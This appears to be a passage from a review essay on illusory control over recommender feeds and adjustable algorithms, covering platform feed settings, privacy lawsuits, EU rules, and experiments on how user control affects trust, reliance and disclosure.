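Some newer controls let people type what they want. On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, users can write "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want to see more or less of (Meta, *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026). The request lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Facebook users can add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026).

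Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows people a list of topics based on their activity and lets them change the list. Social Media Today reports that Instagram began testing it on short videos in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore feed and the main feed in 2026. Meta says in *User Control* that it wants people to be "in charge of the types of content" they see.

Typed requests could give people much more control than a button whose scope is unclear. They could also create a larger illusion of control, because people can ask for things that the recommender can't recognise or doesn't prioritise. A user who edits a list of interests sees the list change at once, but that doesn't show how much the feed has changed. If a request expires after three days, a user who forgets the limit may think it is still affecting the feed on the fourth.

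Auditors could test these tools with pairs of matched accounts, in which one makes a request and the other posts something unrelated. They would need to check the feed on the first, third and fourth days. They could also ask real users to predict the change beforehand.

Other services make control easier to check. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes tools on the social network Bluesky, such as Skyfeed and Graze, that let people build their own feeds from topics, keywords and authors. Someone who asks for posts containing a particular word can see whether each post contains it. X released the source code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land. Code can help outsiders see how a feed ranks posts, but they still need an experiment to measure how much a user's settings change that user's feed.

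### What people think Facebook's settings do

People can't use a setting they can't find, and a setting they misread can give them a false sense of control. In *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) studied both problems on Facebook, where they counted 120 settings.

In the first part of the study, people online judged whether each of 35 settings existed. Twenty-four were real and 11 were invented. The 75 people whose answers were kept got 23 right on average, one fewer than they would have got by saying that every setting existed. About half did no better than chance. People who spent more time on Facebook, or had worked in a job involving it, were more confident but no more accurate.

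Many participants wrongly believed that Facebook had no settings for personalised advertising, so they had influence they didn't know about. In a separate interview study, one person refused to look for such a setting because Facebook made its money from advertising.

That study gave 36 people six settings to find, and everyone whose interview the researchers could analyse had some difficulty. Nine people chose the wrong setting when asked to stop Facebook from using their profile information to target adverts. Four of them turned off adverts based on "data from partners", which covers information from other companies. Ten chose to deactivate their account when asked to delete it permanently, and eight of them believed this would delete it.

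The researchers then guided participants through the settings. Thirty-three of 35 changed at least one, and 20 removed a topic that Facebook had assumed, rightly or wrongly, would interest them. People who stopped Facebook from using partners' data often said they wanted more privacy or a stronger sense of control.

Some of that control was illusory. Eight of the 35 thought that turning off personalisation, or removing interests or advertisers, would reduce the number of adverts, but it did not. Eight thought that turning off personalisation would stop Facebook from giving their personal information to advertisers. Facebook's stated policy was that advertisers had no access to that information anyway, so the setting couldn't provide the protection these people thought they had gained.

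This is more direct evidence of illusory control than an audit provides, because the researchers recorded what people believed as well as what the settings did. But the sample was small, mostly young, and drawn from two areas of the American Midwest, and the researchers didn't measure whether the mistaken belief made anyone trust Facebook more. Some participants were suspicious anyway, and one expected targeted adverts to continue whatever the setting. Hsu and colleagues predict that users will at first explain away a setting's failures or blame themselves, as participants did in the placebo slider experiments, but may lose trust over time.

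### Facebook's settlement and the US test for deception

A company that causes people to misread a setting may be breaking the law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, deception requires a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices or conduct.

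The FTC can find a company's claim deceptive without proving that the company meant to mislead people or that anyone formed a false belief, so a finding of deception doesn't show that users had an illusion of control. For example, if a platform labelled a slider "Popularity" when it only shuffled the items, the label would count as a false statement even if audits and surveys showed that few users believed it. The platform could still argue that the statement wasn't material because nobody would have behaved differently if they had known the truth.

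The FTC's best-known case about settings concerned Facebook's "Friends Only" option, which didn't stop third-party apps used by a person's friends from obtaining that person's data. To prevent that, people had to find a separate setting on another page. In July 2019, the FTC accused Facebook of violating a 2012 order that prohibited it from misrepresenting how far users could control the privacy of their information.

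Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new 20-year order, without admitting the allegations. A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020, so no trial decided whether the settings had deceived people. The FTC proposed stricter terms in May 2023, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, challenged the proposal in court.

Users would have struggled to detect the gap. Someone who tested "Friends Only" by viewing their profile from a stranger's account would have found that it worked, but this test would not have covered the apps.

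### Google's activity settings and Incognito mode

A Google help page told people that if they turned off Location History, Google would no longer store the places they went. But the Associated Press reported in 2018 that a second setting, Web & App Activity, was on by default and could also allow Google to store location data.

Australia's Federal Court ruled in 2021 that Google had misled some Android users about these settings, and in 2022 it ordered the company to pay a A$60 million penalty. The court accepted that other reasonable users would not have been misled. In the United States, Google agreed in 2022 to pay $391.5 million to settle with 40 states over its location practices.

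*Rodriguez v. Google*, a class action filed in California in 2020, concerned the Web & App Activity setting. The plaintiffs had turned off this setting or a related one, and said that Google kept collecting data on their use of other companies' apps through software built into those apps. Google replied that the data were not linked to people's identities and that it had described the settings properly.

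In September 2025, a jury found Google liable on two privacy claims and awarded about $425 million to a class of roughly 98 million people. The jury rejected a third claim, under a state law on computer data access. Google said it would appeal. The jury decided whether Google had invaded users' privacy, so we can't infer from the verdict how many class members had misunderstood the privacy setting at issue.

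A second class action, *Brown v. Google*, concerned Incognito, the private browsing mode in Google's Chrome browser. Its opening page said that people could browse privately and that others using the same device wouldn't see their activity. It also warned that websites, employers and internet providers might still see it. The plaintiffs argued that the page didn't tell them Google itself would collect data through its advertising and analytics tools on other companies' websites.

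In August 2023, the judge refused to decide the case in Google's favour without a trial. Under a settlement filed in April 2024, Google agreed to delete or anonymise billions of browsing records, rewrite its disclosures and let Incognito users block third-party cookies for five years. The class received no money, but individuals could still sue for damages. Incognito did keep browsing out of the device's history, which was the part of its promise that users could easily confirm.

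### European rules on deceptive interfaces and feed options

Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or operating an interface in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article does not apply to practices already covered by EU consumer or data protection law, which narrows its scope considerably.

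Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the TikTok auditors, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't do what it promises is a "dark pattern" and violates the Act. This is his opinion, not a ruling, and the audit only partly supports it, because the "Not Interested" button substantially reduced unwanted videos. A regulator would have to decide what the button's label promises and whether its limited or temporary effect deceives people.

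The European Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, involved Article 25, but the deceptive feature was a badge rather than a setting. The Commission objected that X sold blue "verified" checkmarks without meaningfully checking who was behind an account. This case is closer to unwarranted trust than most disputes over settings, because the badge could lead people to believe that an account belonged to who it claimed.

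Article 27 requires platforms that use recommender systems to explain in their terms the main factors that determine what they recommend, and any options users have to change those factors. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to choose between them from the part of the interface where the recommendations appear. This should make the settings easier to find, but the article sets no minimum for how much an option has to change the feed.

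Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Profiling is the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests. A chronological feed of posts from followed accounts would qualify, and users could largely check the order themselves by reading the dates.

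Such an option is less useful if it keeps turning off. Hsu and colleagues describe earlier research in which Facebook users who chose to see the newest posts first didn't know that the setting later reverted to "Top Stories". In October 2025, an Amsterdam court considered a similar complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom about Facebook and Instagram. It ordered Meta to make the feed not based on profiling easier for Dutch users to reach, and to keep their choice when they moved around the app or reopened it. Meta said it would appeal.

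## When felt control leads to unwarranted trust

Audits and court cases can show what a setting does, but not whether offering it makes people trust a system more than they should. The argument that offering a setting can have this effect has three steps, some better supported than others.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Being able to adjust a system makes people more willing to use it | Several randomised forecasting experiments support this |
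| The increase is about the same for good and bad systems | Largely untested, because the models in those experiments forecast better than the participants |
| A control therefore helps people if the system is better than their alternative, and harms them if it is worse | Experiments have shown the benefit, but the harm is a prediction |

Dietvorst and colleagues told participants how far off the model was on average, and the researchers acknowledge that people may not be willing to use much worse models. Someone who knows a model is bad can refuse it, whether or not it is adjustable. The danger of unwarranted trust is greater when people don't know how accurate a system is, as with most feeds and chatbots.

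Unwarranted trust also does not always cause harm. People can overestimate a model and still benefit from it because it forecasts better than they do, as participants did in the airline experiment. The effect on their errors is easier to calculate than the effect on their trust.

### How much a control could help or harm

Suppose some people use a model and the rest forecast alone. If a control raises the share who use the model by Δp, the average error changes by:

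Δp × (model error − own error)

In the student-score experiments, 47% of people chose to use the model when they couldn't adjust it, and 70% did when they could. The model's average error was 18.2 percentiles, compared with 24.5 for people who forecast alone, so the increase in use lowers average error by about 1.4 percentiles (0.23 × (24.5 − 18.2)). If the model's error were 30 percentiles, the same increase would raise average error by about 1.3.

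In this calculation, the 47% and 70% come from Study 2, but the errors come from the second round of Study 3, in which people chose their own method. People drawn to the model by a control might not have made errors of 24.5 percentiles on their own, and the model with an error of 30 is hypothetical. But Dietvorst and colleagues observed the benefit directly in Study 2, where people offered an adjustable model made smaller errors than people offered a fixed one.

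The formula also assumes that people's adjustments don't change the model's accuracy. This was roughly true of small adjustments to a good model, but people might be able to improve a bad one. To cancel the 1.3-percentile increase, the 70% who used the bad model would have to reduce its error by about 1.8 percentiles on average. With a limit of two percentiles, they would have to move nearly every forecast by almost the full two percentiles in the right direction, but participants with that limit moved forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average.

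With a limit of ten percentiles, participants moved forecasts by an average of five. If every change were that size and none overshot, about 68% of the changes would need to be in the right direction. A tight limit therefore stops people from ruining a good model or fixing a bad one.

### People with control over a flawed model

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, studied what people do with a model's worst forecasts. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, did the forecasting task that Dietvorst and colleagues used. They chose between recommendations from a statistical model and from another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Some had to submit the recommendations unchanged, while others could adjust them freely.

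| | Could not adjust | Could adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over the other person | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in the predictions they submitted, from 0 to 100 | 41 | 48 |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

All three differences were statistically significant. People who could make adjustments were more confident in their predictions, even though those predictions were slightly worse. This is fairly direct evidence that control can produce unwarranted confidence, although the confidence was in the final prediction, not in the model. Participants received no feedback on their accuracy that might have corrected their overconfidence.

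The experiment also isolates the harm done by adjustments, because both sources of recommendations were equally accurate and switching to the model could not reduce anyone's error. The 0.6-percentile increase in error therefore came from the adjustments. In the earlier calculation, 70% of people used the adjustable model. If their adjustments were this harmful, average error would rise by about 0.4 percentiles, less than a third of the 1.4-percentile benefit of greater use.

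People adjusted the worst recommendations less often than the others, and by smaller amounts. They changed 60% of the recommendations that were at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64% of the rest. When they did make a change, it averaged 9.6 percentiles for the worst recommendations and 11.3 for the rest. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake".

That failure may have been unavoidable. Participants had the same information about each student as the model, so the scores it predicted badly would probably have been hard for them to predict too. The result suggests that an override gives little protection against errors that users can't see. It doesn't show whether users would notice a systematic flaw, such as a model that always underrated students from one region.

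Experiments with biased AI come closer to testing this. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, varied the quality of the labels on an AI's training data, whether participants had helped to label it, and whether the AI showed bias. Good labelling made the data seem more credible, which increased trust, but not when the AI showed bias. Visible bias can therefore outweigh the reassurance of good labelling, though this finding concerns label quality and not participants' involvement in the labelling.

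*Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people by the same researchers, tested the effect of inviting users to give feedback. The invitation strengthened people's sense of agency, which was linked to greater trust. But in Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust*, Chen says that the feedback option did not significantly change "behavioral trust" in an AI that showed bias. It also made people less willing to adopt an unbiased AI, especially White participants, who took the request as a sign that the system was less useful. These results suggest that not every form of control makes people accept a biased system.

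In an exploratory analysis, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* examined whether people followed a tool that identifies birds from features such as beak shape when it identified the bird correctly but got some features wrong. Among people who couldn't correct the features, each mistake cut the odds of following the tool's answer by 28%. For example, if 80% would have followed a tool with no mistakes, about 74% would have followed one with a single mistake. People who could correct the features were about as likely to follow the tool however many mistakes it made.

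Control helped here because it stopped people from rejecting a correct answer. It would do harm if it made them equally tolerant of mistakes when the final answer was wrong, but the analysis covered only correct answers, and no image had more than two mistakes. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.042).

There is also evidence that people can recognise a bad system. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers with accuracies of 3%, 76% and 97%, and found that people followed a classifier more when it was more accurate, although errors are easy to notice in a classifier that is wrong 97% of the time. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reports that people who select a forecasting model don't always find the best one but are often good at avoiding the worst, and that managers in some case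 studies corrected poor statistical forecasts.

People may also use a control better if they are suspicious of what they are correcting. In an experiment the researchers describe on the website Good Good Good, participants could correct their own biased ratings. They made more corrections when they believed the ratings came from an algorithm trained on their decisions, which made the final ratings less biased.

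None of these experiments varied both whether people could adjust a forecasting model and whether the model forecast better than they did. Such an experiment would need four groups, each given a good or bad model that was either fixed or adjustable. Participants would see some of the model's forecasts but not its overall accuracy. If adjustability increased use of the bad model as much as it increased use of the good one, the untested step in the argument would hold. If people tried the adjustable bad model, noticed its errors and stopped using it, control would have helped them find the flaw.

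### Trust and missed errors

Extra trust is dangerous if it makes people accept wrong answers. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured trust and reliance as people used a simulated AI. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

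The researchers looked at problems on which a participant had at first disagreed with the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Across the doctors and two groups answering science questions, trust's correlation with overreliance ranged from 0.50 to 0.78, and its correlation with rejecting correct advice ranged from −0.90 to −0.74.

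These correlations are probably higher than they would be for individual decisions, because the researchers grouped decisions by trust level and correlated the group averages. They also didn't assign trust at random, so people who knew little about a subject may have both trusted the AI more and accepted more of its mistakes. Still, the AI's underlying accuracy stayed the same, so changes in a person's trust did not reflect changes in it.

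People with higher trust rejected the AI's correct advice less often but accepted its incorrect advice more often. If a control increased trust, whether it reduced mistakes overall would depend on how often the AI was right when it disagreed with the user. Likewise, the benefit in the forecasting calculation depends on whether the model or the person makes larger errors.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar pattern in people who read an AI's step-by-step reasoning, which sometimes contained flaws. People who reported more trust detected fewer flaws. Participants noticed contradictions and made-up facts more easily than missing steps. Their trust depended most on whether they agreed with the AI's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed.

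Users who reword a question until a chatbot agrees with them may therefore trust its answer more and check it less. The experiment did not let people steer the AI, so this is an inference from its results.

Having the final say doesn't prevent overreliance either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people decided whether to use an AI's suggestions on 122 questions selected for low confidence. They adopted 77% of its correct suggestions and 61% of its wrong ones. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), incorrect AI support also affected people's judgments of defendants.

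These studies link trust or advice to missed errors, but they did not give a control to some participants and withhold it from others. A single experiment is still needed to test both whether a control raises trust and whether the extra trust causes overreliance.

### Control over personal data

Privacy research offers clearer evidence that people take more risks when they feel in control. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2013) reports three experiments on what students were willing to disclose. It compares the problem to driving, where research suggests that people who wear seat belts are more reckless. Disclosure is a behaviour, like reliance, but the experiments did not measure trust in a system.

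In the experiment closest to a real privacy setting, 134 students answered ten questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs. Some learned that answering a question gave the researchers permission to publish the answer. Others had to give permission by ticking a box, either one for the whole survey or one for each question.

The boxes gave people more control, because they could answer a question without allowing publication. Yet people with boxes released more information. Compared with the group without boxes, willingness to disclose was about 25 percentage points higher with one box and 36 points higher with a box for each question. Everyone who was offered a single box ticked it. In another group, everyone also agreed to publish their gender, age and country of birth, which made them much easier to identify.

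Brandimarte and colleagues argue that control over releasing information distracts people from their lack of control over what others do with it. A tick box lets people stop a researcher from publishing an answer, but readers can still pass on any answer that is published. Similarly, Facebook's "Friends Only" setting limited who could see a post but didn't prevent friends from sharing what they saw.

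Reduced worry seems to explain only a small part of the effect. After the researchers accounted for people's stated privacy concerns, the increase in disclosure fell from 25 points to 22 with one box, and from 36 to 30 with a box for each question. The boxes may also have made publication seem like a normal part of participating in the study.

The other two experiments reduced people's control. In the first, 132 students answered 40 questions for profiles on a planned campus website. Some learned that the site would publish every profile, and others that it would publish a random half. Students answered 80.8% of the intrusive questions when publication was certain but only 61.5% when it was uncertain, even though their profiles were then half as likely to be published.

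The second experiment, with 200 students, repeated this result and confirmed that people felt less in control when publication was uncertain. It also varied whether only students or both students and faculty could see the profiles. Adding faculty made people less willing to answer intrusive questions, but this effect was smaller when publication was certain and students felt more in control. The paper reports p = 0.052 for the effect in the certain group, although its test statistic corresponds to about p = 0.39. The effect was smaller in that group whichever p-value is correct.

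Random publication adds uncertainty as well as removing control. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) ran an online field experiment on why people who say they care about privacy still disclose so much, and concluded that uncertainty about risk drives this seeming inconsistency. Uncertainty alone might explain the website results. It explains the tick-box result less easily, because no group in that experiment faced random publication.

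Brandimarte and colleagues mention another of their own studies, which varied the audience and had consistent results. An independent replication of the tick-box experiment would be more valuable. They accept that no objective standard can show that a student disclosed too much, but argue that people responded strongly to a tick box and not to a real increase in how easily others could identify them. In *Gone in 15 Seconds*, Acquisti, Adjerid and Brandimarte (2013) conclude that even making privacy controls simpler might not improve people's decisions.

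### The case for benevolent deception

Perhaps designers should sometimes use a placebo control if it makes people feel better. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) define benevolent deception as deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. They argue that researchers have focused on eliminating malicious deception and overlooked cases in which deception helps.

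Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes some of these cases. Researchers have experimented with rehabilitation robots that understate how much force patients are using, to help them push past a sense of weakness. A retirement home in Düsseldorf put up a fake bus stop where residents with dementia could wait safely after wandering off. Both deceptions serve a goal that the person deceived, or someone caring for them, would probably endorse.

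Many people accept this reasoning in medicine. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 76% of participants thought a placebo treatment was acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21% thought placebos were never acceptable. But the designer of a placebo feed slider can't be certain that it will help. Hsu and colleagues found only a small gain in satisfaction in their own experiments, which they count as another argument against such controls.

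It can also be unclear who benefits. Prindle Institute (2016), an ethics centre, repeats a claim that dummy thermostats cut service calls by more than 75%. The occupants may have felt more comfortable, but they may also have stopped reporting cold rooms, which would benefit the building's owner without making the rooms any warmer.

The main moral objection concerns autonomy, because someone who wrongly believes that a setting works can't make an informed choice about whether to rely on it or look for something better. For similar reasons, the American Medical Association prohibits placebo treatment without the patient's informed consent. Hsu and colleagues add that people use social media for many purposes, including news, so no single deception is likely to suit them all. A false popularity setting could mislead people about how widely others share a view.

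They allow for rare exceptions. A platform might ignore requests to "see more like this" from a user with an eating disorder who keeps searching for dieting videos. It might also tell someone who has been scrolling through distressing posts for hours that there is nothing new. Even then, the platform could often protect the user openly by explaining that it limits such videos or suggesting a break.

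Deception can also shift blame to the user. When early electronic telephone exchanges in the 1960s misdirected a call, engineers let it go through to the wrong number. Most callers assumed they had misdialled, hung up and tried again, according to Adar's account in Pacific Standard. The network kept its reputation because people blamed themselves. Participants in the feed experiments also blamed themselves for unexpected posts. A wrong number does little harm, but people who blame themselves for a medical tool's errors may keep using it when it needs repair.

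People may trust a designer less once they discover the deception, but the evidence for this popular argument is limited. Collins argues that people who discover they were deceived in one experiment will be less trusting in later ones, although this concerns research participants, not product users. Some Pennsylvanians assume that working crossing buttons are fake, which may be an example of such distrust. If they believe this because they have heard about dead buttons elsewhere, deception by some cities has made people trust working buttons in other cities less.

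For adjustable algorithms, deception also seems unnecessary. The option to adjust forecasts attracted people to the model even though Dietvorst and colleagues told them how little they could change. A designer with a good model can offer a small control and be honest about its limits. Srinivasan and Thomason tried deception on people whose trust was low. For ten seconds, their program displayed a message that the AI was thinking, although it did no extra reasoning. This did not stop people from rejecting correct advice.

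A placebo control is easiest to defend when the user wants comfort and no decision depends on whether the control works. It is much harder to defend when it leads someone to accept a forecast, share personal data or stop checking an AI's work, because the deception then changes what they do and can harm them more than the comfort helps.

### Remedies and their evidence

Designers can reduce users' false beliefs about a control by previewing its effect, reporting what it changed, stating its limits or showing how accurate the system is. These remedies correct different mistakes, and none guarantees that users will rely on the system appropriately.

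A preview for a feed slider could show the first ten posts before and after the change, with their like counts. A user could then see that the "most popular" setting had brought up a post with four likes. A preview would be less useful for a forecast, because users can't tell whether a change has made the forecast more accurate.

Studies of AI writing tools offer some indirect evidence on checking a system's plans in advance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts that encourage people to think critically about an AI's plan for a piece of work. It counted failing to notice an error in the plan or draft as overreliance. The choice of prompt made a significant difference in some comparisons but not others. Showing people a plan may therefore not be enough if they have no good way to check it.

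A report after the change needs to cover the outcome the user cares about. A message that the shuffling slider had replaced all ten posts would be true, but it would strengthen the illusion. A useful report would show that the average number of likes had not risen. It should also compare the result with what would have happened without the user's input. Otherwise users may take credit for changes they didn't cause, as some of Honeycutt and colleagues' participants did when the face detector seemed to improve.

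Forecasting tools could easily make this comparison once the true results are known. For example, they could show a user that the model's average error was 18 percentiles and that the user's changes had raised it to 20. In Study 3, participants learned only the average error of the forecasts they had submitted. They could compare it with the 17.5 percentiles they had been told to expect, but not with the model's error on the same students.

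Telling users a control's limits is worthwhile, but it doesn't remove the control's appeal. Participants in the forecasting experiments knew the limits, and even the tightest one barely reduced the model's popularity. It would be more informative to tell users the most a control can improve the result, as well as the most it can change it.

Showing users how accurate a system is addresses their trust in it more directly, though it doesn't always change their behaviour in the right direction. In the 2015 experiments, seeing the model's errors made people less willing to use it, even though it forecast better than they did. A model's average error is easy to misjudge on its own. People also need to know their own average error, because the benefit of using the model depends on how much smaller its error is than theirs.

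People also can't tell from an average which answers are wrong. The simulated AI in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments displayed a confidence level with each answer. In one version these levels matched its accuracy, and in another they were too high. Trust correlated with overreliance in both versions, so accurate confidence levels did not solve the problem.

A display's design can also hide a model's flaws. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared two displays of the same biased model. The display designed to make the bias less noticeable reduced perceived bias by 0.27 standard deviations and raised trust by 0.20, with almost no change in how well people understood the display. The extra trust was unwarranted because the model had not changed.

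Some of the best experimental evidence supports interrupting people when their trust is high. Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI give reasons its answer might be wrong when participants rated their trust above 8 out of 10. This reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% in those cases and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8% to 20%. A forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance. The reasons worked less well when the AI gave them every time, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

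This remedy is hard to use outside an experiment because it requires detecting when a user's trust is high. Participants reported their trust after every problem, which few users of a real product would tolerate. The researchers tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but the estimates were not accurate enough. They tested the remedy with an AI that gave advice, so it may work differently for people who have just adjusted a setting and feel that the answer is partly their own.
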